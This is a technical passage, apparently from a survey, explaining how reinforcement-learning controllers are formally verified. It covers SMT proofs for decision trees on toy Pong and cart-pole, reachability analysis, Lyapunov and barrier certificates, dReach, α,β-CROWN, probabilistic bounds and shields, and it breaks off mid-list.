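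That number is almost exactly 1,000 times −π², the reward for hanging straight down without moving, so the formula apparently never started the pendulum swinging. Every term in the formulas that Cyranka and colleagues tuned for this task contains either the sine of the angle or the angular velocity. Both are zero when the pendulum hangs still, so the formula applies no force. In this case, a careful reader could have found the worst starting state without any search.

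The deep networks also had bad cases. In the cart-and-pole task, one of them averaged a reward of 761 over 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of only 18, in a simulator with half the original time step. In the same simulator, the search found a starting state with a score of −396,075. The two numbers are not on the same scale, because the search also penalised high speeds and let runs continue after the cart had left its permitted range. But nothing in the 100 ordinary episodes suggested that such a run was possible.

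## How is a property of a controller proved?

Unlike a search for bad starting states, a proof has to cover every run that the specification applies to. It needs four ingredients:

- a model of the dynamics, which gives the next state for each state and action
- a set of starting states
- a specification
- a controller in a form that the solver can handle, such as a tree with a linear formula at each leaf

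*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a specification can be impossible to satisfy. Singapore's driving handbooks suggest leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and they forbid crossing a solid double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked in a narrow lane with such a line, no controller can pass the vehicle and obey both rules.

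The model has to include everything that affects the run. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car with three components that each worked well alone. The planner could choose a sharp turn, the steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, and a safety system braked when the car strayed from its path towards an obstacle. Braking tightened the steering limit, so the car could get stuck in an intersection, repeatedly starting and stopping. Proving a property of any one component would not have revealed this problem.

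### Turning "every run is safe" into a formula

Suppose a sweeping robot moves along a straight track with a drop at the 8-metre mark. Its controller is a decision tree with one test: at 6 metres or beyond, move back 3 metres; otherwise, move forward 2. The robot starts anywhere between 3 and 5 metres. In the model, every move covers exactly the commanded distance. The specification is that the position x always stays below 8. For ten steps, the claim to prove is:

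If 3 ≤ x₀ ≤ 5, and for each t from 0 to 9 either (xₜ ≥ 6 and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 3) or (xₜ < 6 and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 2), then xₜ < 8 for each t from 0 to 10.

For any controller π, deterministic model f, set of starting states S₀ and set of safe states S_safe, the same claim reads

[s₀ ∈ S₀ ∧ ⋀ₜ sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ))] ⇒ ⋀ₜ sₜ ∈ S_safe,

where ∧ means "and", ⋀ₜ means "and" over all time steps, and ⇒ means "implies".

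To prove the claim, an SMT solver searches for values that satisfy the claim's negation. "If A, then B" is false only when A holds and B doesn't, so the negation describes a run that meets all the conditions on the left but still reaches an unsafe state. If the drop were at 7.5 metres, the solver could return x₀ = 3.6, from which the robot moves to 5.6 and then to 7.6. With the drop at 8 metres, no values satisfy the negation, which proves the claim.

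The branches of a tree make the proof easier because each leaf has one simple update. With two leaves and ten steps, there are 1,024 possible sequences of branches, but only three can occur in this example. The solver can rule out many sequences at once. For instance, the robot starts below 6 metres, so it can't move back on its first step, which eliminates half of them. A state machine policy restricts the sequences further, because it can only make the mode changes in its diagram. A neural network also has branches, one for each combination of active and inactive units, but usually far more than a tree.

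*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) rewrites neural controllers as equivalent trees and considers two ways to verify the closed loop. The first is the method above, which the paper calls "one-shot" verification because a single formula covers the whole run. The second, reachability analysis, covers a few steps at a time. It computes a set that contains every state the system can reach in those steps, then repeats the computation from that set. In the robot example, the interval from 3 to 5 metres becomes 5 to 7 after one step. These smaller problems are often easier to solve, but the computed sets may be too large. Any excess carries over to the next set, so the method may report a danger that no real run would encounter.

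Both methods cover only a fixed number of steps. An inductive invariant removes this limit. For the sweeping robot, one such invariant is the set of positions from 3 up to, but not including, 8 metres. It contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones. From a position between 3 and 6, the robot moves to one between 5 and 8. From 6 or beyond, it moves to one between 3 and 5. The robot can therefore never leave the set, so checking a single step proves that it is always safe.

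The hard part is finding the right set. The interval from 3 to 7 metres also contains the starting states, but it isn't an invariant, because the robot moves from 5.5 to 7.5. A controller may still be safe if one candidate set fails.

### Toy Pong

The toy version of Pong that Bastani and colleagues verified has one paddle, at the bottom of the screen, and a wall at the top in place of an opponent. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high. Five numbers make up the state: the ball's position (x, y), its velocity (v_x, v_y), and the paddle's position x_p. The ball bounces without losing speed, and its vertical speed is between 1 and 2 units per step. The paddle extends L = 4 units to either side of its centre. The player loses if the ball reaches the bottom where there is no paddle:

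y = 0 and (x ≤ x_p − L or x ≥ x_p + L).

The goal was to prove that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts. The researchers used an invariant of the second kind, a set to which the system always returns within a bounded time. They chose the states in which the ball is in the top half of the screen, and set the bound at

⌈2 · 20 / 1⌉ = 40 steps.

Even the slowest ball can travel down the full height of the screen and back up within 40 steps. A missed ball ends the game and never returns, so if every ball that starts in the top half comes back to it within 40 steps, the paddle can't have missed. The same argument then applies from the ball's new position, so a proof about 40 steps covers a game of any length.

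The dynamics are piecewise linear. In open space, the ball's new position is (x + v_x, y + v_y). When it hits a side wall, v_x changes sign, and when it hits the top or the paddle, v_y does. The tree divides the state space further, because each leaf moves the paddle left, moves it right or keeps it still. Together, the bounces and the leaves define regions S₁ to S_k, each with a single linear update βᵢ. The formula for one step is

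φₜ = ⋁ᵢ (sₜ₋₁ ∈ Sᵢ ∧ sₜ = βᵢᵀsₜ₋₁),

where ⋁ᵢ means "or" over all regions. In other words, the old state lies in one of the regions, and the new state follows from that region's update.

The 2018 paper has "implies" where this formula has "and". With "implies", the formula would always be true, because "if the state is in S₁, then …" holds automatically for any state outside S₁, and every state lies outside at least one region. It would therefore allow any next state, and the ball could jump anywhere. The proof could not have succeeded with such a formula, so "implies" is presumably a misprint.

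Let ψₜ mean that the ball is in the top half at step t. The solver has to look for a failure of the form

ψ₀ ∧ φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φ₄₀ ∧ ¬ψ₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬ψ₄₀,

where ¬ means "not". This describes a ball that starts in the top half and doesn't return to it in 40 steps. The formula has 41 states of five numbers each, or 205 unknowns. The tree has 31 nodes and therefore 16 leaves, so there are about 10⁴⁸ conceivable sequences of leaves, not counting the bounces. The researchers simplified the problem by considering only balls that start on their way down, and by showing only that the ball ends up moving upwards, since it then reaches the top half whatever the paddle does. Each check with the solver Z3 took just under five seconds.

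As the first section described, Z3 initially found a counterexample near the edge of the screen, and Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a node. The neural network the tree had copied didn't fail in this case, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it failed in others.

They found a second repair, lengthening the paddle by one unit, which raises L from 4 to 4.5. The verifier proved that the player never loses with this change either. But this repair changes the game rather than the controller, so the proof doesn't apply to play with the original paddle.

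The researchers made both repairs by hand. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) instead included the proof in the search for a program. Their toolchain starts from a neural policy and generates a simpler deterministic program that is guaranteed to be a safe controller.

### Cart-pole, from ten steps to two hundred

Bastani and colleagues also verified a tree that moves a cart to the right while keeping its pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, each starting between −0.05 and 0.05. The specification is that the pole never leans past a set limit.

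The researchers had no invariant for this system, so they made two approximations. They checked only the first ten steps of a 200-step episode. They also replaced the true dynamics with a linear model, s′ ≈ As + Ba, where A and B are fixed matrices. This replaces the sine of the pole's angle with the angle itself, an error that grows from 0.00002 at 0.05 radians to 0.02 at 0.5 radians. Z3 proved the property in 1.5 seconds for a tree with one test and two leaves. The researchers suggested that an invariant, together with linear upper and lower bounds on the true dynamics, might make both approximations unnecessary.

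König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, examined what happens after step ten. They used reachability analysis with boxes, which are ranges of values for all the state variables. At each step, their verifier does the following:

1. It cuts each box along the tests of the tree, so that every piece has a single action.
2. It calculates where each piece moves. Interval arithmetic yields a new box that is certain to contain every possible next state, and usually a little more.
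3. It discards duplicates, and boxes that lie inside another box with the same action.
4. It checks whether any remaining box extends outside the safe set.

Each test in the tree compares one variable with a constant, so every cut divides a box exactly into smaller boxes. A sloping boundary would produce pieces of other shapes.

If no box leaves the safe set, the property holds. If one does, this may be a false alarm caused by the extra space in the boxes. On CartPole, the median excess in a single step was at most 0.02% of the box's width, but the excess can build up over many steps. For example, a box that barely overlaps a neighbouring leaf produces an extra piece with a different action.

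The researchers trained new CartPole trees and tried to verify six that scored almost perfectly: three extracted with VIPER and three trained directly by reinforcement learning. All six were safe for the first ten steps, which matches the 2018 result. None could be verified for 200 steps, and for one of them the proof reached only step 27.

For two of the VIPER trees, the researchers also found actual runs that failed before step 200, so those were not false alarms. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a state. These were not the trees from 2018, and the task was slightly different, but the result shows that a ten-step proof implies little about the rest of an episode.

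König and colleagues then used the failures to improve the trees. Training from a state that is already unsafe doesn't help, because the controller can't recover from it, so the method traces each unsafe box back along the actions that led to it, by 10 steps on CartPole. It then resumes reinforcement learning, starting half of the episodes from these earlier states and the rest from normal ones. The verifier checks the new tree, and the cycle repeats.

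They also applied the method to MountainCarContinuous, a version of the mountain-car task, where the specification is that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. Earlier proofs covered only 15–30% of these positions. For comparison, the researchers ran the same cycle with all training episodes starting from normal states.

| | CartPole | MountainCarContinuous |
|---|---|---|
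| Proved before retraining, on average | 63.8 steps | 55.7% of starting positions |
| Proved with counterexamples | at least 92.7 steps on average | all positions in 53 of 60 runs |
| Proved without counterexamples | at least 85.2 steps on average | all positions in 46 of 60 runs |
| Average reward before and after, with counterexamples | 496 → 423 | 84 → 92 |

The counterexamples helped, but ordinary retraining with repeated checks achieved most of the improvement. The benefit on CartPole was mainly speed, since two rounds with counterexamples proved as many steps safe as ten without them. The verifier proved no CartPole tree safe for all 200 steps, and it ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples, so the table gives lower bounds. The CartPole trees also earned less reward after retraining, probably because training episodes stopped at step 200 while the reward counted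 500 steps.

For MountainCarContinuous, König and colleagues used zonotopes instead of boxes. Zonotopes are symmetrical shapes that can be slanted. If a faster car is always further along the track, for example, a slanted shape can follow this relationship, while a box also has to include slow cars that are far along. Linear motion turns a zonotope into exactly another zonotope, but the pieces left after cutting one along a test of the tree usually aren't zonotopes, so the verifier has to enclose each piece in a larger zonotope. Other verifiers for trees work in continuous time or remove the limit on the number of steps. One from 2024, which König and colleagues describe, removes the limit by grouping states into a finite number of abstract ones.

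The trees in these experiments have only a few inputs. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) extracts trees of 1,800 to 4,200 nodes from the neural policies of teams of three, five or seven agents. The trees agree with the networks 97.9% of the time. The probabilistic model checker PRISM then calculates upper bounds on the probability of safety violations. All the safety properties passed for every team size. But the paper doesn't claim that these bounds are provably conservative, and supports them with random simulations instead, which are weaker evidence than the proofs for toy Pong or MountainCarContinuous.

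### Proving that a system settles

Stability means that the system settles at its goal. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it does so.

The standard way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function. This is a function V that behaves like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction, which keeps falling until the marble rests at the bottom. If the goal is at s = 0 and the closed loop follows the equation ṡ = f(s), the function must satisfy three conditions in a region around the goal:

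- V(0) = 0
- V(s) > 0 for every other state s
- V̇(s) = ∇V(s) · f(s) < 0 for every other state s

V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves, so the last condition means V keeps falling until the system reaches the goal.

Take a system with one variable and the equation ẋ = −x + x³. From 0.5 it moves towards zero, but from 2 it runs away. With V = x², the rate of change is

V̇ = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²),

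which is negative whenever x lies between −1 and 1 and isn't zero. The region of attraction is therefore the interval from −1 to 1, without its endpoints.

With more variables, it is hard to check the sign of V̇ everywhere. A grid with 100 values for each of four variables has 100 million points, and checking them all still leaves out the states in between. If V and f are polynomials, sum-of-squares optimisation avoids the grid by searching for a way to write a polynomial as a sum of squares, which proves that it is never negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². Computers can do this search efficiently.

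In the one-variable example, we can prove stability for all states with V ≤ 0.9 by writing

−V̇ = 0.2x² + 2x²(0.9 − x²).

Inside this region, 0.9 − x² is at least zero, so neither term is negative. The first term is positive except at the goal, so V falls everywhere else in the region. In general, the computer searches for the multiplier (here 2x²) and the largest ρ for which the proof works on the region V ≤ ρ. With the same multiplier and ρ = 1.1, the first term would become −0.2x², and the proof would fail.

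Bastani and colleagues used this approach on cart-pole. Since the trees they had trained for reward were not stable, they extracted a new one from an iterative linear quadratic regulator (iLQR), a model-based controller from control theory that is stable near the goal. The new tree has three nodes, with a linear formula at each leaf. They chose V(s) = sᵀPs and found a matrix P that works for a linear approximation of the dynamics. They then searched for the largest ρ under a more accurate approximation, a Taylor polynomial of degree 5, which replaces sin θ, for example, with θ − θ³/6 + θ⁵/120.

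The search took 3.9 seconds and gave ρ = 3.75. According to the researchers, this guarantees that the system settles if all four variables start within 0.03 of zero, or about 1.7 degrees for the pole's angle. These states form a box with about 13% of the volume of the starting set in the ten-step safety proof, though the full region of attraction is larger than the box.

The guarantee covers only a neighbourhood of the goal because the calculation uses only the formula from the leaf that applies there. The researchers take the region for that formula and keep the part where the tree uses it. This leaves a gap, because a run that starts in that part could cross into states where the other leaf applies before it settles. One can close the gap by reducing ρ until the first leaf applies throughout the region V ≤ ρ. The proof is also for the polynomial model rather than the exact equations, although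 the error in the sine is negligible at such small angles.

For comparison, the researchers tried checking the Lyapunov conditions by enumerating states. After more than ten minutes, this method had verified a region with only 10⁻¹⁵ times the volume of the one from sum-of-squares optimisation. In 2018 they knew of no other way to prove stability for neural policies, but Marzari and colleagues list newer methods that verify neural Lyapunov functions.

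### Parking and δ-completeness

The equations for Inala and colleagues' parking car contain sines and cosines, and the policy switches between modes at thresholds. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) point out in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* that the general satisfiability problem becomes undecidable once formulas over the real numbers can include the sine function, which means no algorithm can settle every case.

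Their solution is to relax the question slightly. For a chosen positive number δ, the solver gives one of two answers:

- "unsat": the original formula has no solution.
- "δ-sat": a weakened formula has a solution. Weakening replaces each condition such as x = 0 with |x| ≤ δ.

A solver that always gives one of these answers correctly is δ-complete. If the variables are bounded, such a solver exists for a wide range of functions, including sines and the solutions of many differential equations. The proof uses a grid of points so fine that no function in the formula changes by more than a quarter of δ between a state and its nearest grid point. Every exact solution therefore has a nearby grid point that almost satisfies the formula. If no grid point almost satisfies it, the original formula has no solution. If one does, that point satisfies the weakened formula. Practical solvers instead use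 a more efficient search that discards whole intervals at a time.

*δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) introduces the tool dReach, which applies this to hybrid automata. dReach writes a formula that describes a run with a limited number of mode changes and a limited time in each mode. The run starts in an allowed state, follows the equations of the current mode, jumps to another mode when a switching condition permits it, and ends in an unsafe state. If the formula is unsatisfiable for every number of mode changes up to the limit, dReach reports that the system is safe within these bounds.

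The formula has to distinguish when a system may switch modes from when it must. In the parking policy's forward mode, the car must start backing up once it is 0.31 metres from the car in front. If the formula only allowed the switch at that distance, it would include runs in which the car keeps going and crashes. The formula must therefore also require the car in front to be at least 0.31 metres away at every moment in the forward mode.

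dReach's running time depends on more than the size of the system. In the 2014 tests, it took 14 seconds for a quadcopter model with four modes and three mode changes, and 135 seconds for a heart model with eight modes and 23 changes. It did not finish in a reasonable time on a much simpler system with three variables, because its differential equation solver handled that system's equations badly.

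dReach was used to check that the parking policy never makes the car hit either of its neighbours. With δ = 0.1, the tool proved the policy safe for up to seven modes. With δ = 0.24, it found that a small perturbation of the model could make the car hit the one in front. After both distance thresholds were raised to 0.5 metres, dReach proved the policy safe at δ = 0.24.

Seven modes were enough for the car to leave the space from a significant fraction of the starting states, but not from all of them. Each time the car backs up, the run uses one forward mode and one backward mode, and it ends with another forward mode and the straightening mode. A run that backs up k times therefore passes through 2k + 2 modes, so a complete run of at most seven modes can back up at most twice. The proof doesn't extend to tighter spaces where the car must back up more often.

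Under the definition that Gao and colleagues give, these results don't show that the original policy tolerates every perturbation of up to 0.1. "Safe" means that the exact model doesn't reach an unsafe state within the bounds, and "δ-unsafe" means that the weakened model reaches a weakened version of the unsafe set. Both can be true at once, in which case the tool may return either answer.

For example, suppose a robot always stops 10 centimetres from an obstacle, and δ is 20 centimetres. The robot never crashes in the exact problem, so "safe" is a correct answer. "δ-unsafe" is also correct, because the weakened problem can count any distance of up to 20 centimetres as a crash. A "safe" result therefore doesn't show that the robot would still be safe if its stopping point shifted by 20 centimetres.

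The proof at δ = 0.1 therefore guarantees only that the original parking policy is safe in the exact model for up to seven modes. The answer at δ = 0.24 shows that a perturbation of that size can cause a crash. For the edited policy, a "safe" result at δ = 0.24 again applies only to the exact model. The tool found no collision even with the looser conditions, which suggests but doesn't prove that the car now has more room to spare.

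The size of δ is also hard to interpret physically. The same number applies to every condition in the formula, whatever its units, so δ = 0.1 can mean 10 centimetres in a distance and 0.1 radians, or almost 6 degrees, in a heading. Several conditions can shift at once. If the car's position is off by 0.24 metres and any gap of up to 0.24 metres counts as a collision, the two shifts add up to 0.48 metres, which is more than the original threshold of 0.31 but slightly less than the new one of 0.5.

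To prove that the car stays safe under perturbations, one has to include them in the model. For instance, the steering angle in the forward mode could be an unknown between 0.30 and 0.40 radians instead of exactly 0.35. The solver would then search for a crash at any angle in this range, and a "safe" answer would apply to all of them.

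## Can a neural controller be verified directly or guarded by a verified one?

The proofs in the previous section all concern simple controllers, such as trees and state machines. If researchers could prove the same properties of a neural network, safety would no longer be a reason to replace it with a readable controller. Replacing a network can hurt performance. In TORCS, the neural driver lapped both training tracks faster than the program that imitated it. Replacement can also introduce new faults. The toy Pong tree could miss a ball near the edge of the screen where the network it copied did not.

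One way to keep the network is to verify it directly. Another is to let it act but have a simpler, verified controller take over when the network proposes an action that might be dangerous.

### Verifying a single decision

The most mature tools examine one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues define the verification problem by a network, a set of inputs it may receive, and a set of unsafe outputs. The verifier checks whether any of those inputs leads to an unsafe output, and it doesn't need a model of the environment to do so.

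Suppose a tiny network sets a robot's speed v, in metres per second, based on its distance x from an obstacle, in metres:

v = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The robot's speed equals its distance x from the obstacle when x is at most 1 metre, and is 1 when x is greater. We want to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.5 when x is between 0 and 2.

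The simplest method, interval propagation, calculates a range for each quantity in turn:

| Quantity | Computed range |
|---|---|
| x | 0 to 2 |
| x − 1 | −1 to 1 |
| ReLU(x) | 0 to 2 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 to 1 |
| v | −1 to 2 |

The last range combines the largest value of the first unit with the smallest value of the second, and vice versa. But the first unit outputs 2 only when x is 2, and the second outputs 0 only when x is at most 1, so a speed of 2 is impossible. The range includes it because interval propagation doesn't track that both units depend on the same x.

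If the computed range excluded the unsafe speeds above 1.5, it would prove the property. Here the range includes some unsafe speeds, but the result is inconclusive because those speeds may never occur. A range entirely above 1.5 would prove that every input is unsafe. Marzari and colleagues define a violation in this setting as a computed set that is entirely unsafe, but a network can also violate the property when only part of the set is unsafe.

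### Linear bounds and splitting

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

for any α between 0 and 1. In other words, the unit's output lies between two straight lines. With α = 1, the lower line for the second unit in our example is x − 1. Since x is never negative here, the first unit outputs exactly x, so

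v ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1,

which proves the property. With α = 0, the lower line is zero and the result is only v ≤ x ≤ 2, so the choice of α matters.

The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes automatically. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how it handles larger networks. The verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with its upper or lower line, until it has a linear function of the inputs that bounds the output. The extreme values of a linear function over a box are easy to calculate. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

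If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the inputs into smaller regions and computes new bounds for each, a procedure called branch-and-bound. In the example, even α = 0 is enough after a split at x = 1, because the bounds are then exact on both sides. The second unit is always off below 1 metre, so v = x, and always on above 1 metre, so v = 1.

When there are many inputs, the choice of which one to split makes a big difference. One rule is to cut the longest side of the box, but it often works better to cut the side that contributes most to the spread of the current linear bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of regions at once. α,β-CROWN can also split on whether a unit is on or off, without dividing the inputs.

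Before computing any bounds, the tool usually searches for a counterexample with gradient descent. If the speed limit in the example were 0.9, this search could find x = 1.5, where the speed is 1. The tool reports "verified" if it proves the property, "falsified" if it finds a counterexample, and "unknown" if it runs out of time.

The exact problem is NP-hard, but in practice the bounds are often enough to decide whether a property holds after a few splits. Marzari and colleagues compared tools on policies for tasks such as CartPole and LunarLander, checking whether sensor noise could change an action. Tools based on linear bounds outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

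According to Manganaris and colleagues, many verifiers handle only shallow or moderately deep networks built from piecewise-linear units such as ReLU. Robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which most of these tools can't analyse.

### Following the closed loop

Proving that the robot avoids the obstacle takes more than proving that it keeps to its speed limit, because the verifier has to analyze the robot's motion over many steps, for instance by reachability analysis.

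Suppose the robot chooses a new speed every half second and starts between 0.4 and 0.8 metres from the obstacle. At these distances its speed equals its distance, so each step halves the distance. The robot therefore gets closer and closer without ever touching the obstacle. But a verifier that computes separate ranges for distance and speed gets a different picture:

| Steps taken | True distance | Computed distance |
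|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 to 0.8 m | 0.4 to 0.8 m |
| 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 m | 0 to 0.6 m |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 m | −0.3 to 0.6 m |

In the first step, the computed range includes a robot that is 0.4 metres away and moving at 0.8 metres per second, which is impossible because the nearest robots are also the slowest. The true range halves with each step, but the computed range grows by half and includes collisions after two steps.

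Linear bounds on the whole loop avoid the problem in this example because they use the fact that the speed equals the distance, which makes the next distance exactly half the current one. With several state variables, however, the verifier loses some of the relationships between them whenever it encloses the possible states in a box, and the extra states in the box carry over to the next step.

Marzari and colleagues describe the same weakness in a method from 2021 that uses linear bounds to follow a neural controller and its environment together. Its sets become more conservative as the horizon grows, and splitting them to regain precision takes more computation. Such multi-step methods have no standard benchmarks, so it's hard to say which scales best.

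### Learned certificates

An invariant avoids this growth because it requires checking only one step. In the example, the set of all positive distances is an invariant. Within 1 metre, the robot halves its distance, and from further away it moves only half a metre, so the distance stays positive however long the robot runs.

For more complicated systems, researchers often train another neural network as a certificate, a function whose properties prove something about the closed loop. Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles, are one type. A barrier function B proves safety. It is negative in every unsafe state, and the system starts where B is zero or more. If the closed loop satisfies

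Ḃ(s) ≥ −c·B(s)

for some positive c wherever B is zero or more, B can fall only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the system never enters an unsafe state.

Training alone doesn't guarantee that a learned certificate is valid. According to Manganaris and colleagues, the chosen type of network may not be able to represent a valid certificate, and training checks the conditions only at sampled states. A verifier therefore has to check the conditions everywhere in a region.

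Li and colleagues show how α,β-CROWN can do this for a Lyapunov function V. Let g(s) be the state that follows s under the neural controller, and let R be a box around the goal. V is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For some κ between 0 and 1, the verifier checks that every state s in R satisfies

[V(g(s)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(s) and g(s) ∈ R] or V(s) ≥ ρ.

The condition includes the "or" because the verifier accepts only boxes, while the region we want to certify, where V is below ρ, usually has a curved boundary. States outside that region pass automatically. From any state inside it, V falls by at least the fraction κ at each step and the system stays in the region. With κ = 0.1, V drops below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps. To cover disturbances such as wind, one can add their possible values as further inputs and adapt the condition.

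The verifier's bounds can also guide training. They change smoothly with the network's weights, so gradient descent can improve the bounds instead of only correcting individual counterexamples. Li and colleagues report that, for a quadrotor with six state variables moving in a vertical plane, this produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Their detailed example, the Van der Pol oscillator, has only two state variables.

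Barrier functions in continuous time are harder to check because the condition contains the gradient of a neural network. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) name network size and the number of state variables as the two main obstacles. SMT solvers scale poorly with network size, and sum-of-squares methods generally require polynomials. Vertovec and colleagues compute linear bounds on the gradient layer by layer, combine them with bounds on the dynamics, and subdivide the state space where the resulting bounds are too loose. This lets them verify larger networks than SMT-based methods can, including networks with smooth activations rather than ReLU.

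These certificates are *control* barrier functions, which prove only that a safe action exists in each state of the region. A neural policy may still choose a different action, so the proof helps only if a filter blocks actions that violate the barrier condition. Marzari and colleagues note more generally that learned certificates shift the burden of verification rather than remove it, since someone must verify the certificate.

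### Policies that act at random

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. For such a policy, it may be more useful to know how likely failure is than whether it is possible. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) calculates an upper bound on the probability that a policy reaches an unsafe state within k steps.

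The method groups the infinitely many states into finitely many regions. Within one region, the network may give an action a probability of 0.01 in some states and 0.05 in others, so the method records the interval from 0.01 to 0.05. The result is an interval Markov decision process, an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within ranges. At every step, a solver then uses the least favourable part of each region and the least favourable probabilities.

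Suppose that a robot near an obstacle crashes if it fails to brake at any of the next three steps, and that the interval for its probability of not braking has an upper end of 0.05 at each step. The upper bound on the probability of a crash is then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If the true probability of not braking is always 0.01, the robot crashes only about 3% of the time. Dividing the regions into smaller ones narrows the intervals and lowers the bound, but makes the model larger.

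Bacci and Parker tested policies with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units each. In most cases, the table lists the largest number of steps they could check within three hours. The bounds for each task depend on the shape of the regions, how finely the method divides them, and whether it merges overlapping ones.

| Task | Steps | Loosest bound | Tightest bound | Time for the tightest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
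| Keeping a ball bouncing, few starting states | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 min |
| Keeping a ball bouncing, more starting states | 20 | 0.63 | 0 | 33 min |
| Following another car | 7 | 0.62 | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Balancing a pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 69 min |

A bound of 0.62 therefore doesn't mean that the car is likely to crash. A more precise analysis of the same task showed that the probability is at most 0.031. Even that may be an overestimate, and it covers only seven steps. The exact probabilities that Hudák and colleagues calculated for their finite-state controllers have neither limitation, but calculating them requires an environment with finitely many states.

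### Finding all the unsafe inputs

When a network fails verification, a single counterexample gives little idea of how widespread the problem is. Some methods instead try to find every input in a region that leads to an unsafe action. Developers could use these inputs to collect more training data where the network fails, build a guard for those states, or estimate the remaining risk.

This problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. Marzari and colleagues compare an exact method with three approximate ones. Coverage is the share of unsafe inputs that a method finds, and error is presumably the share of the reported region that is safe.

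| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
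| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin (flying in formation) | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, accepting about 90% coverage made the calculation hundreds to thousands of times faster. ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe gain most of their speed by giving only probabilistic guarantees.

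The approximate maps are useful for finding weaknesses, but not for proving safety. At 75% coverage, a quarter of the unsafe inputs are missing, so a controller that avoids only the mapped regions can still choose an unsafe action. A guard would need a map guaranteed to contain every unsafe input, even if it also contains some safe ones. Methods for computing such maps exist, but according to Marzari and colleagues they scale poorly to large policies. Like the tools for single decisions, these methods don't account for what happens after the action.

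### Guarding a network with a shield

A shield lets a network act but replaces any action that could lead out of a set of states already proved safe, so the network itself does not need to be verified.

Take the sweeping robot from the previous section, whose rule (back 3 metres from 6 metres or beyond, otherwise forward 2) keeps it at positions from 3 up to, but not including, 8 metres, where the drop is. Suppose a neural network now controls the robot, with the rule and this invariant as its shield:

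- At 5 metres, the network proposes to move forward 2.5 metres. This leads to 7.5, which is inside the invariant, so the shield allows it.
- At 7 metres, the network proposes to move forward 1.5 metres. This leads to 8.5, so the shield applies the rule instead, and the robot moves back to 4.
- At 4 metres, the network proposes to move back 2 metres. This leads to 2, which is far from the drop, but the shield blocks the move because the proof doesn't cover that position.

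Every step ends inside the invariant, either because the shield checked the network's action or because the rule never leaves the invariant. The last case shows that a shield can also block harmless actions, though larger invariants make this less common.

This differs from run-time monitoring, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as checking for errors during operation so that a person can halt the robot and intervene. Monitoring works on much more complex robots because it needs no proof that a safe alternative exists, but its guarantees are weaker.

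### Learning the shield together with its proof

In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019) built shields automatically for systems with continuous states and actions. Their method takes a trained network, equations for the environment, a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. It then searches for a simple program and an invariant that proves the program safe.

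For a pendulum that must stay upright, the programs have the form θ₁η + θ₂ω, where η is the angle and ω the angular velocity. The search changes θ₁ and θ₂ at random and moves them in the direction that makes the program behave more like the network, with a large penalty for reaching unsafe states. The result was −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes the pendulum left when it leans right and vice versa.

To prove such a program safe, the method looks for a polynomial E(s) that is positive in every unsafe state and at most zero in every starting state, and that never increases from one step to the next. The states where E is at most zero then form an invariant. Sum-of-squares optimisation finds the coefficients of E.

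A single linear formula may not be safe from every starting state, so Zhu and colleagues add more as needed:

1. Pick a starting state that no proof covers yet, and draw a region around it.
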